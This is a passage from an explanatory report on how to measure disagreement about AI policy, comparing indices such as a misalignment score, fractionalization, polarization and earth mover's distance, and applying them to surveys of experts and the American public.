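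Bryson Gillette's fuller breakdown allows a better calculation, because about 12 of those 38 points are people who chose normal business processes and so clearly have a goal. The table below follows the firm in grouping them with those who want AI as quickly as possible, and assigns the null goal to the 4 percent unaccounted for. It also shows the scores for superhuman AI, calculated the same way.

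| Conflict values | Expert-level AI, summary figures | Expert-level AI, full breakdown | Superhuman AI, full breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the groups conflict fully | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| "Other" or ambiguous answers count as null goals | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Also, "never" and "halt until safe" conflict at 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

With the full breakdown, the lowest score for expert-level AI rises from 0.08 to 0.22, but the range remains wide. The conflict values also affect the scores more than a large difference in opinion does. Many more Americans would permanently rule out superhuman AI than expert-level AI, yet the two scores differ by at most 0.08 for any given set of conflict values. Changing the conflict values moves each score by more than 0.4.

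Much of the drop comes from counting people with the null goal as agreeing with everybody, which is a generous assumption about someone who gave an ambiguous answer. Bryson Gillette found that the ambiguous group on expert-level AI favored having government regulators decide how to develop it, so these people have views on who should govern AI, even if they have no clear view on how fast it should come. A researcher could instead count only people who took a side, as Jang and colleagues did when they compared contention on Twitter with polls and votes. Among the 74 percent of Americans with a clear position on expert-level AI, the score is 0.60 if all the positions conflict fully, compared with 0.33 when everyone else is included with a null goal.

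The value of 0.2 for "never" and "halt until safe" is also a judgment about the future. The two groups would disagree only about AI that had been proven safe, so 0.2 can be read as a 20 percent chance of such a proof within the period under study. With the full breakdown and ambiguous answers as null goals, the score is approximately 0.19 + 0.14*c*, where *c* is the conflict value for these two groups. An analyst who thinks proof is impossible would report 0.19, and one who expects it next year would report 0.33. Their scores would differ because they disagree about AI safety research, although they would appear to disagree about American public opinion.

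Pollsters could reduce this guesswork by asking respondents whether they would accept each of the answers they didn't choose. The conflict value for two answers could then be the share of people choosing either one who would refuse the other. The 2025 poll didn't ask this, but many of its respondents supported both heavily regulated development and an immediate pause, so full conflict between all answers is unrealistic. The bottom row of the table seems the most realistic of the three for decisions about the next year or two, though it probably understates disagreement by treating everyone who gave an ambiguous answer as content with any outcome. Anyone who publishes such a score should also publish the conflict values and the scores that other plausible values would give.

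### What the model leaves out

Kierans and colleagues list their assumptions in an appendix and suggest ways around some of them.

The calculation assumes that conflict is symmetric, so that Ruth's goal conflicts with Omar's exactly as much as his does with hers. But Ruth may have more to lose. A halt would delay Omar's cures until a later government lifted it, while a race that produced a superintelligence nobody could control would be a permanent loss for Ruth. Letting an analyst enter two values for each pair would be easy but would help little, because the formula averages over both orders and the score would still not show who has more to lose. For example, 0.3 in one direction and 0.9 in the other would give the same score as 0.6 in both.

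In the model, each agent can also have only one goal per problem area. Kierans and colleagues give the example of a person who wants to eat a cookie for pleasure but also wants to eat less sugar. They suggest splitting "eating a cookie" into "consuming sugar" and "having the experience of eating a cookie", so that the person has one goal in each area. They suspect any such problem can be split this way but haven't tested the idea.

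Splitting a problem area into smaller ones can remove a disagreement over AI from the misalignment score. Suppose Ruth and Omar both want to avoid a catastrophe and both want cures for diseases, but Ruth cares more about the catastrophe and Omar more about the cures. If "how fast to develop AI" becomes two areas, one for catastrophes and one for cures, Ruth and Omar have the same goal in each and their misalignment score is 0. They still disagree about halting AI development, because a halt would trade one goal for the other. Kierans and colleagues suggest combining the sub-areas into a final judgment according to each person's weights. This could make the score reflect the disagreement again, but they leave the method for future work.

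The model also doesn't account for power. Every agent is equally likely to be drawn, whether it runs an AI company or has never used a chatbot. If 950 people want a pause and 50 people who build AI want to continue, the score is only about 0.10, although the 50 may well get their way. Kierans and colleagues say that a researcher could give agents unequal chances of being drawn, but they recommend against it because they want the model to help align AI more fairly. Equal chances make sense for measuring public opinion, but they make the score a poor guide to whether a dispute will be settled, or in whose favor.

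The geometric mean of the weights has a similar effect. If one side doesn't care at all, the weighted conflict is zero however much the other side cares. Suppose a translator gives a weight of 1 to whether AI companies may train models on her work, while an executive who wants to use it gives the question a weight of 0.04. Even if their goals exclude each other, their weighted conflict is √(1 × 0.04), or 0.2. With an ordinary average of the weights, it would be 0.52. Kierans and colleagues chose the geometric mean partly because it reduces the score when one agent cares a lot and the other very little. This works well if the indifferent side will give way. But the executive may never hear from the translator, or may ignore her, and then the executive's indifference makes things worse for her.

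Kierans and colleagues assume that people without a goal conflict with nobody, but they recognize an exception for persuasion. A campaigner who wants everyone to demand a halt conflicts with people who have no view and want to be left alone. For such cases, Kierans and colleagues suggest giving the null goal a conflict value above zero or adding goals such as "Mind my own business". They also acknowledge that the model does not account for goals that support each other and measures opinion at only one moment. Researchers could repeat the calculation over time to track changes.

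In the article that Stuff republished, Kierans proposes surveying people about their values but admits that stated goals and preferences sometimes don't fully reflect what people want. If researchers used survey answers as goals, any distortion from a question's wording would carry over into the misalignment score.

There is little sign that anyone has used the model on real preferences. The later papers that Kierans lists on a personal website are about managing the risks of advanced AI and automating moral reasoning, not new applications of the score. One use Kierans and colleagues have in mind is a policy requiring new AI models to reach certain alignment scores for a given set of problem areas and preference data. Such a policy would also need to specify the conflict values, because otherwise a company could meet the requirement by assigning lower ones without changing its AI model.

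## When do different measures give different answers?

Two measures of disagreement can rank the same countries in opposite orders. Suppose people in one country split evenly between two preferred AI futures, and people in another split evenly among four. Social scientists have a measure of how likely two randomly chosen people are to disagree, which ranks the second country as more divided. They also have a measure of how close a population is to splitting into two equal camps, which ranks the first country as more divided, and that kind of division may be more dangerous. Measures for ratings, rankings and gaps between named groups can conflict in similar ways.

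### Two camps or four

Fractionalization is the chance that two randomly drawn people belong to different groups. To calculate it, a researcher needs only the share of people in each group, written π:

fractionalization = 1 − Σπ²

Here each group is the people who choose the same future. The misalignment score of Kierans and colleagues is the same number when the population is large, the goals fully conflict, and the weights are equal and full.

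Polarization is the degree to which a population gathers in a few large, distant camps. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol (2005), in *Ethnic Polarization, Potential Conflict, and Civil Wars*, measure it from the same shares with the Reynal-Querol index:

Reynal-Querol index = 4Σπ²(1 − π)

The index is 1 when two groups have half the population each, and it falls as the population moves away from that split.

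| Population | Fractionalization | Reynal-Querol index |
|---|---|---|
| Two camps of 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Three equal camps | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Four camps of 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With only two groups, the Reynal-Querol index is always twice the fractionalization, so both measures rank such populations in the same order from least to most divided. With three or more groups, the rankings can differ. A group that makes up a share π of the population adds π(1 − π) to fractionalization, which is the chance that the first person drawn belongs to the group and the second doesn't. The Reynal-Querol index weights this chance by π, so large groups count for more.

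Now suppose the four camps form two alliances, one for slowing AI down and one for speeding it up. Fractionalization falls from 0.75 to 0.50, because many people who used to disagree now back the same program. The Reynal-Querol index rises from 0.75 to 1.

Fractionalization is more useful to a government that wants to know how many people a single policy would disappoint. If the government picks one of four equally popular futures, three-quarters of the population will not get their first choice, compared with half if there are two. The Reynal-Querol index is more useful to someone worried about deadlock or open conflict, since two equal blocs can each stop the other, while four small ones have to bargain.

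The evidence that the distinction matters comes from civil wars. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol studied 138 countries between 1960 and 1999 and found that ethnic polarization predicted civil war, while ethnic fractionalization did not. Guatemala, for instance, was 55 percent Ladino, 42 percent Maya and 3 percent other groups, which gives a fractionalization of only 0.52 but a Reynal-Querol index of 0.96. Other researchers, who took into account that wars tend to persist from one period to the next, did not find the effect. People can also change their views on AI far more easily than their ethnicity, so even a solid result about civil wars wouldn't show that the index predicts conflict over AI.

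### Where one camp ends

Unlike most ethnic groups, camps of opinion don't have names, so researchers have to decide which people to group together. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, for example, the "never" and "halt until safe" groups could count as two camps or one. The table covers only people with a clear position, and the remaining camp wants development to go ahead.

| | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
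|---|---|---|
| Three camps: fractionalization | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Three camps: Reynal-Querol index | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Two camps: fractionalization | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Two camps: Reynal-Querol index | 0.71 | 0.64 |

Americans look slightly more divided over superhuman AI than over expert-level AI when they are sorted into three camps. When two of the camps are combined, they look slightly less divided over superhuman AI, because the combined camp is so large. Both measures give the same ordering under each grouping, so this reversal comes from the grouping rather than the choice of measure.

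A researcher could instead have a computer sort people into camps by their answers. But *Conditional Values* (2026) warns that profiles built from questions about AI, such as enthusiasts and skeptics, will differ in their attitudes to AI because those attitudes were used to define them. A more demanding test is to group people by their broader values, without using their views on AI, and see whether the same camps appear.

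### How far apart the camps are

Neither formula so far takes into account how different the futures are. A country split between a total halt and an unregulated race gets the same scores as one split between strict and slightly less strict regulation. In 1994 the economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed a measure that includes distance. It needs each group's share and its position *y* on a scale:

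polarization = *K* Σ Σ πᵢ^(1+α) πⱼ |yᵢ − yⱼ|

The sum runs over every ordered pair of groups. The distance |yᵢ − yⱼ| represents how alienated people feel from the other group, and the extra power α represents how strongly they identify with their own. *K* only sets the scale. With α at 0 and *K* at 1, the formula is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. For polarization, α can be anything above 0 up to about 1.6. With α at 1, *K* at 4 and every pair of different groups equally far apart, it is the Reynal-Querol index.

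Suppose people rate the right pace of AI development from 1 (stop) to 7 (as fast as possible). The table uses *K* = 1. Its last two columns are on different scales, so values can be compared only within a column.

| Population | Reynal-Querol index | Esteban–Ray, α = 1 | Esteban–Ray, α = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 1, half at 7 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.99 |
| Half at 3, half at 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
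| A quarter each at 1, 3, 5 and 7 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.27 |

The Reynal-Querol index gives the two moderate camps at 3 and 5 a higher polarization score than the four camps. The Esteban–Ray measure with α at 1 gives the two camps a lower score, because the four camps include people at both extremes. With α above about 1.3, the two camps score higher again. Anyone who reports an Esteban–Ray figure should therefore state the α used, and preferably whether a different one would change the ranking.

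Esteban and Ray narrowed the choice to this family of formulas by listing properties that any measure of polarization should have. *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization* (2025) shows that their proof relied on an unnecessary assumption, that individuals are infinitely divisible. Without that assumption, a broader family of formulas has the same properties.

### Ratings: spread and agreement

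When people rate a policy from 1 to 7, most researchers describe the disagreement by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean:

variance = Σ(x − mean)² / n

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The political scientist Cees van der Eijk objected that these figures don't measure how far answers concentrate around one point, and in 2001 he proposed an agreement index, *A*. It runs from 1, when everyone gives the same answer, through 0, when every answer is equally common, to −1, when half of the people are at each end of the scale.

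To calculate *A*, a researcher slices the chart of answers into horizontal layers. The bottom layer is as tall as the least common answer that anyone gave, the next layer is as tall as the least common answer in what remains, and so on. Within a layer, every answer that appears is equally common. Ecker (2010), in *User-written Stata Program*, gives the formula for each layer:

*A* = *U* × (1 − (*S* − 1)/(*K* − 1))

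*K* is the number of answers on the scale and *S* the number that appear in the layer. *U* is 1 if those answers are next to each other, and lower if there are gaps between them. To find it, the researcher takes every set of three answers of which exactly two appear. *TU* is the number of sets whose missing answer is at one end, and *TDU* the number whose missing answer is in the middle:

*U* = ((*K* − 2) × *TU* − (*K* − 1) × *TDU*) / ((*K* − 2) × (*TU* + *TDU*))

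The final score is the average over the layers, weighted by the number of people in each. *An Introduction to the R Package Agrmt* (Ruedin, 2023) gives an example with 1,000 people, of whom 530 chose 5 on a seven-point scale and 210 chose 3. The answers form seven layers, and the score is 0.61.

Suppose two towns of 100 people rate a halt to AI development from 1 to 7. In Northtown, 90 people answer 7 and 10 answer 1. In Southtown, 20 people choose each answer from 2 to 6.

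Northtown has two layers. The first contains the 10 people who answered 1 and 10 of those who answered 7. All five of its sets of three have the gap in the middle, so *U* is −1.2 and the layer scores −1.2 × 5/6 = −1. The other 80 people all answered 7, so their layer scores 1. The town's agreement is (0.2 × −1) + (0.8 × 1) = 0.60. Southtown has a single layer with no gaps, and its agreement is 1 − 4/6 = 0.33.

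| | Northtown | Southtown |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 3.24 | 2.00 |
| Agreement (*A*) | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Northtown has the higher variance, which indicates more division, but it also has the higher *A*, which indicates more agreement. Variance squares each answer's distance from the mean, so the 10 people at the far end have a large effect. A mayor who wants to know whether the town has a settled view should use *A*, while one who wants to know whether anyone will be furious with the decision should look at variance, or just count the people at the far end. *A* also doesn't show what people agree on, since it equals 1 both in a town where everyone answers 1 and in a town where everyone answers 7.

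Variance treats every step on the scale as the same size, which may be wrong if moving from 6 to 7 means going from support to militancy. *A* requires only that the answer options have an order and that there are at least three of them. Both measures could be calculated from existing research on AI policy. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025), for example, non-experts used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate proposals such as having schools promote healthy use of generative AI.

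### Same favorite, different rankings

Rankings allow a comparison that favorites alone would get wrong. Suppose three professional groups each agree on a ranking of five governance scenarios.

| Place | Nurses | Teachers | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | International treaty | National regulation | National regulation |
| 2 | National regulation | International treaty | Company self-regulation |
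| 3 | Halt | Halt | National project |
| 4 | National project | National project | Halt |
| 5 | Company self-regulation | Company self-regulation | International treaty |

Kendall's tau distance is the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. It is also the fewest swaps of neighboring items needed to turn one ranking into the other. Five scenarios make 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs. The nurses and teachers have different favorites, but they disagree only about the order of the treaty and national regulation, so their distance is 1 out of 10. The teachers and investors have the same favorite, but they put the other four scenarios in exactly opposite orders. Those four make 6 pairs, so the distance is 6 out of 10.

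The distance counts every swap equally, whether at the top or the bottom of the ranking, so it is a poor measure when only the winning outcome will take effect.

### Disagreement without camps

Ruth, Omar and Lena don't belong to groups with an official ranking. *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three properties of a whole population of such individuals. Agreement means people have similar rankings, diversity means their rankings cover the whole range of possible rankings, and polarization means they form two opposing camps.

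The agreement index is the gap between the larger and smaller shares of voters on each pair of options, averaged over all pairs. If 80 percent prefer a halt to a race and 20 percent prefer the race, the gap for that pair is 0.6. The index is 1 when everyone has the same ranking and 0 when every pair is evenly split.

People can split evenly on every pair of scenarios in very different ways. With three scenarios, half of the people could rank the halt first, regulation second and the race last, while the other half rank them in the reverse order. Alternatively, all six possible rankings could be equally common. Agreement is 0 in both cases, but only the first population is divided into two opposing camps.

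To tell them apart, Faliszewski and colleagues look for compromise rankings. Let κ₁ be the smallest total number of swaps between everyone's ranking and a single compromise. Let κ₂ be the smallest total when there are two compromises and each person counts only the swaps to the nearer one, and so on for κ₃ and beyond. With *n* people and *m* pairs of options,

polarization = 2(κ₁ − κ₂) / (*n* × *m*)

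diversity = (κ₁ + κ₂/2 + κ₃/3 + …) / (*n* × *m*)

For six people in two opposite camps, κ₁ is 9, and κ₂ is 0 because each camp gets its own ranking. Polarization is therefore 2 × 9 / (6 × 3) = 1. For six people who each have a different ranking, κ₁ is also 9, but adding a second compromise ranking lowers the total only to 4.

| Population | Agreement | Diversity | Polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
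| Everyone has the same ranking | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two opposite camps | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| All six rankings equally common | 0 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

The 0.56 is high for a population with no camps. Faliszewski and colleagues report 0.23 for the same even spread over eight options, and 0.02 for 500. When there are few options, some people will have nearly opposite rankings even if the population has no camps. Surveys about AI usually offer few options, so researchers should compare a polarization score with the value for an even spread over the same number of options.

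This distinction affects how to read a figure in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), in which Americans submitted 275 statements about how a chatbot should behave and voted on them. The researchers picked principles for a model by group-informed consensus. They also calculated a "polarization index" for each statement, which is 1 minus the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed. The median was 0.25, which is a split of 87.5 to 12.5 if nobody passes. In the terms of Faliszewski and colleagues, this index measures disagreement, not polarization. The low median supports the paper's conclusion that people mostly agreed, but it doesn't show whether there were camps. If an eighth of voters dissented from each statement, they could be the same people each time or different people.

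Some surveys let people tick every option they find acceptable. *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections* (2026) extends the three ideas to such answers. It also defines polarization by two camps, but acknowledges that three or four united but hostile camps could also count as maximally polarized. The lower Reynal-Querol score for four camps therefore reflects a definition of polarization that a reasonable person could reject.

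### Comparing named groups

A government may want to know how far AI experts are from the public, regardless of divisions within each group. The simplest measure is the difference between the two groups' means. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public. Each person rated 15 of 71 short scenarios, such as "AI creates many jobs", from −100 (useless) to 100 (useful). The experts averaged 15.3 and the public −5.2, a gap of 20.5 points.

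The standard deviation within each group was about 60 points, three times the gap, so by this measure the groups look nearly indistinguishable. But much of the spread probably comes from the scenarios, since one person can find AI useful for diagnosis and useless in court. The study's statistical test of the gap implies that people's averages across scenarios had a standard deviation of only about 32 points. If those averages follow a bell curve, a random expert has a higher average than a random member of the public about two times in three. The gap is therefore substantial, but too small to reliably guess someone's opinion from their profession.

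Means can also hide a difference completely. Suppose all engineers rate a halt at 4 out of 7, while half of the public rate it at 1 and half at 7. Both means are 4. Lupu, Selios and Warner (2017), in *A new measure of congruence*, brought the earth mover's distance into political science to compare the preferences of voters and politicians more fully. It treats one group's answers as piles of earth and finds the least work needed to rearrange them into the other group's piles. On a scale with *K* answers,

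distance = Σ |F(k) − G(k)|, for k from 1 to *K* − 1

F(k) and G(k) are the shares of the two groups who answered k or lower. For the engineers and the public, the shares differ by 0.5 at each of the six steps, so the distance is 3. On average, members of the public would have to move their answers 3 points to match the engineers.

But the earth mover's distance doesn't measure how much individuals from the two groups disagree. Suppose the engineers are also split evenly between 1 and 7. The groups now have identical distributions, so the distance drops to 0. A random engineer and a random member of the public still differ by 3 points on average, because half of such pairs agree and half differ by 6.

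Small samples inflate the measured distance between groups. *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias* (Hung, 2026) considers 500 citizens and 50 representatives on a scale from 0 to 10. Even if both samples came from the same distribution of opinion, they would rarely match exactly, and because the distance can't be negative, the errors don't cancel out. If opinion were spread evenly over the scale, chance alone would produce a distance of about half a point on average. Hung's remedy is to shuffle the labels "citizen" and "representative" many times, recalculate the distance each time, and check whether the real distance is unusually large compared with the shuffled ones.

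The problem is worse in conjoint experiments when a researcher compares the complete proposals that two groups choose. Six features with three versions each make 729 possible proposals, so most will be chosen rarely or never. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment had only eight possible proposals, which would make such a comparison much more reliable.

AI researchers use the earth mover's distance mostly to compare people with machines. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) uses it to compare language models' answers with those of American social groups, dividing it by its largest possible value, *K* − 1. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) prefers it to measures that don't count a shift from "strongly agree" to "agree" as smaller than a shift from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The same calculation would also work for comparing how two groups of people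 answered a question about AI.

### Matching the measure to the question

A researcher should choose the question before the measure, and ideally before seeing the data, because someone who tries several measures can usually find one that makes a population look united or divided. Most polls about AI record a single choice or a rating, so researchers cannot calculate ranking measures from them. In the table, "none known" means there seems to be no published application of the measure to people's preferences about AI.

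| Question | Data needed | Measure | Use on preferences about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely are two people to want different futures? | One choice per person | Fractionalization | In simulations, as the misalignment score |
| How close is the population to two equal blocs? | One choice per person | Reynal-Querol index | None known |
| Are there large camps that are far apart? | Camps with positions on a scale | Esteban–Ray measure | None known |
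| How widely do ratings spread? | Ratings | Variance | Common, as standard deviations |
| Do ratings gather around one answer? | Ratings with three or more levels | Van der Eijk's *A* | None known |
| How different are two rankings? | Full rankings | Kendall's tau distance | None known for policy rankings; *Beyond Polarization* used a related statistic for the order of people |
| Is the population evenly split on each pair of options? | Full rankings or yes/no votes | Agreement index | An equivalent index, for statements about chatbots |
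| Does disagreement come from two camps or many views? | Full rankings | Faliszewski and colleagues' polarization and diversity indices | None known |
| Is one group more favorable than another? | Ratings from both groups | Difference between means | Common |
| Do two groups have different distributions of opinion? | Ratings from both groups | Earth mover's distance | Mostly for comparing language models with people |

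## Which groups disagree, and by how much?

If most nurses want a halt to AI development and most investors want a race, the groups differ in direction, and either policy would disappoint most people in one of them. If 90 percent of nurses and 60 percent of investors want a halt, the groups lean the same way but differ in intensity, and a halt would please most people in both. Intensity here refers to the share of a group that wants an outcome, so nearly all nurses could want a halt without any of them feeling strongly about it.

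### Experts and the public

In 2024 the Pew Research Center put the same questions to AI experts and the American public. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 5,410 adults, recruited by random sampling of home addresses, and 1,013 experts living in the United States who had written papers for or spoken at one or more of 21 AI conferences.

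| Question | Experts | Public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| More excited, or more concerned, about AI in daily life | 47% excited, 15% concerned | 11% excited, 51% concerned | Direction |
| AI will probably benefit me, or harm me | 76% benefit, 15% harm | 24% benefit, 43% harm | Direction |
| Want more control over how AI is used in my life | 57% | 55% | Almost none |
| Fear too little regulation more than too much | 56% | About 60% | Almost none |
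| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI well | 53% | 62% | Intensity |

The two groups hold nearly the same views on regulation, even though the experts are much more enthusiastic about AI.

On some questions, experts disagree more with each other than with the public. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025), a chapter of the same Pew report, shows that 55 percent of experts and 59 percent of the public had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, a gap of 4 points. Among experts, the figure was 60 percent at universities and 39 percent at private companies, a gap of 21 points.

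The experts differed even more by gender. Sixty-three percent of the men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 36 percent of the women and 17 percent of the public, so the women were closer to the public than to the men. The figure for all the experts was 56 percent, which implies that about three-quarters of them were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50 percent. Pew did not weight the experts' answers, because nobody knows exactly who makes up the profession, so the size of the gap between experts and the public depends partly on who replied.

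Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked more directly about policy. In October 2023 they surveyed 120 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences and 400 registered US voters. Each person rated the likelihood and impact of 18 scenarios, ranging from a loss of privacy to human extinction. Voters gave higher ratings on both scales, and the gap was wider for impact. But both groups thought existential disasters less likely than economic or ethical harms, and more damaging if they happened, so the disagreement was one of degree.

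When the respondents then chose who should manage the risks, more than half of each group picked international treaties, intergovernmental organizations and nonprofits over national governments or companies. The groups differed on the other two options. About 26 percent of voters and 15 percent of experts picked companies. That leaves less than 24 percent of voters for national governments, so companies were the voters' second most common choice.

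The last choice was about pace: accelerate AI progress, maintain it, slow it down or pause it indefinitely. Voters were significantly more likely than experts to want it slowed or paused. A statistic called Cramér's V gives a rough idea of how much more. With two groups, it is

*V* = √(χ² / *n*)

where χ² is the result of the standard test for a difference between groups and *n* is the number of people. *V* is 0 if the groups answer identically and 1 if they have no answers in common. The paper's figures give about 0.33 for pace and 0.19 for who should manage the risks, so the groups were further apart on pace. But *V* doesn't show whether a gap is one of direction or of intensity. It could be 0.33 if most experts wanted to keep going, or if most of them wanted to slow down and even more voters did.

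Two features of the survey may have affected these answers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 experts and only 120 responded, a rate of 1.5 percent, despite an offer of $50 for ten minutes' work. Both groups had also just rated 18 ways in which AI could harm society, with no benefits on the list, which probably made slowing down more attractive to them.

The policy question on which groups most clearly lean in opposite directions is whether to build AI that might have feelings. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024 about systems that could perceive or feel things from a point of view of their own. Among the public, 41 percent agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems and 31 percent disagreed, compared with 17 percent and 59 percent of researchers.

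The gap between the public and researchers changes when the questions involve government. Sixty-six percent of researchers opposed a government ban on conscious AI, and the public also leaned against one, by 41 percent to 31. The public leaned towards wanting developers to hold back, but against forcing them to. On immediate regulation, 66 percent of the public were in favor, while researchers split almost evenly, 41 to 40. The public was also more favorable than researchers to governments discouraging the development of such systems, though neither group had a majority in favor. The claim that the public wants to stop conscious AI and researchers don't is true of only one of these questions.

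Kierans and colleagues' model can convert such percentages into the chance that two people take opposite sides. In the table, people who are neutral, unsure or equally excited and concerned conflict with nobody. The regulation figures are approximate because they count everyone who was neither unsure nor worried about too little regulation as worried about too much.

| Question | An expert and a member of the public | Two members of the public | Two experts |
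|---|---|---|---|
| More excited or more concerned about AI | 26% | 11% | 14% |
| Never build AI with subjective experience | 29% | 25% | 20% |
| Too little or too much regulation | 27% | 29% | 26% |

Conflict over excitement about AI is about twice as likely between researchers and the public as within those groups. The two groups lean in opposite directions on building AI with subjective experience, but two members of the public are nearly as likely to disagree about it as a researcher and a member of the public. Group membership makes no difference to the likelihood of conflict over regulation. Nationality can matter more than expertise. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country conjoint experiment, the preference for safety over innovation ranged from 22 points in Britain to almost nothing in China.

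### What pace do AI researchers want?

Most of these comparisons date from 2023 and 2024, and researchers' views on the pace of AI development seem to have shifted since then. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues and found them divided over whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. By November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping development of the most capable AI models (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

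The public leans the same way as researchers. A month earlier, 64 percent of Americans had told the Associated Press and NORC that AI was developing too fast. If both results hold up, any remaining disagreement between the two groups about pace is over how strongly they hold this view.

The two questions are not equivalent, though, because someone can think AI is moving too fast without supporting a particular remedy. "Slowing or stopping" also combines people who want longer gaps between models with people who want no more models at all, and those groups could disagree sharply about a bill. The public's priorities for government also favor caution. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. Ortutay and Sanders report that about half thought it highly important for the government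 to promote technological innovation, and slightly fewer said the same about competing with China.

Averages for "researchers" also hide differences between professions, which Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to measure. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 (10 percent) responded. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and asked when "we should build" it: never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible.

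No profession came close to consensus. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided, with 36 percent preferring rapid development.

These groups are very small. Field reports that 66.3 percent of respondents were academics, 16.3 percent worked in industry, 9.3 percent were safety researchers and 8.1 percent did something else. Those percentages exactly fit a total of 86 people, split 57, 14, 8 and 7, but not a total of 111. The 36 percent of industry respondents would then be five people. Even if Field had drawn those 14 at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 61 percent.

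Field also asked people to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows average ratings, where 3 is neutral.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | Direction |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | Unclear |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | Intensity |
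| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 | Intensity |

The safety researchers' averages on all nine of Field's statements are sevenths (1.57 is 11/7), so it seems only seven of them rated the statements. One person changing an answer from 1 to 5 would raise an average by 0.57. The first gap would remain, since an average of 2.14 is still well below neutral. The second is unclear because the academics' average of 3.18 is so close to neutral (3) that chance could explain whether it falls above or below.

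A bigger worry is that most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship program in Cambridge, which also supported Field's work. People who choose the same program and then spend a summer talking to each other may agree more than safety researchers do in general. The survey gives some evidence that the professions differ, but it can't show what safety researchers as a profession want.

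The label "industry" is also ambiguous, since it could cover both an engineer who builds fraud detectors for a bank and a scientist at OpenAI. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more skeptical than the company researchers that automation would lead to explosive growth. In Field's earlier survey, people in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated. These results can both be true if researchers at the leading companies differ from the rest of the industry, so a survey of people in industry should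 record which part of it each person works in.

### Splits among people who worry about AI

People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI also disagree about what to do, and much of what they say about their own divisions rests on impressions. Measuring a split requires asking a defined set of people the same questions and counting the answers. An observer who has met many of the people involved may well describe a split correctly, but without such a count nobody can check its size or how many people fall outside it.

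For *Poll on De/Accelerating AI* (2025), a user of LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss the risks of AI, posted a list of positions and asked readers to mark each one "agree" or "disagree". About 30 people voted. The most popular position was an immediate pause, provided it was global. Voters also strongly supported making progress very slow through regulation, and pausing if AI caused a major disaster or greatly accelerated its own development. They strongly disagreed that AGI should never be built. A pause by one country alone got close to zero support.

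That "close to zero" score is hard to interpret. If the forum calculates it by subtracting disagreements from agreements, it could mean that hardly anyone cared about a unilateral pause or that voters split evenly over it. Even a random sample of 30 voters would have a margin of error of about 18 points, and these voters chose to take part. The poll's author warns of selection bias but concludes that the forum's community seems to prefer a global pause now or soon. That conclusion reasonably describes the people who voted, but the poll is much weaker evidence about the community as a whole.

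Two months later, Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, wrote in the same forum that people who identify with AI safety increasingly fall into two camps, though he did not measure the split (*Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, 2025). Camp A thinks superintelligence is inevitable and wants its own company or country to build it first, and safely. Camp B thinks nobody should race to build it. According to Tegmark, Camp A tends to favor voluntary commitments by companies, while Camp B tends to favor binding safety standards like those for medicines.

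Tegmark's evidence was mostly personal experience and a comparison of two petitions. People from both camps had signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. When Tegmark invited the heads of the leading American AI companies to sign the 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence, none did. But he conceded that employment is an imperfect guide to people's views, because someone at a top company had told him that only fear for their career kept them from signing.

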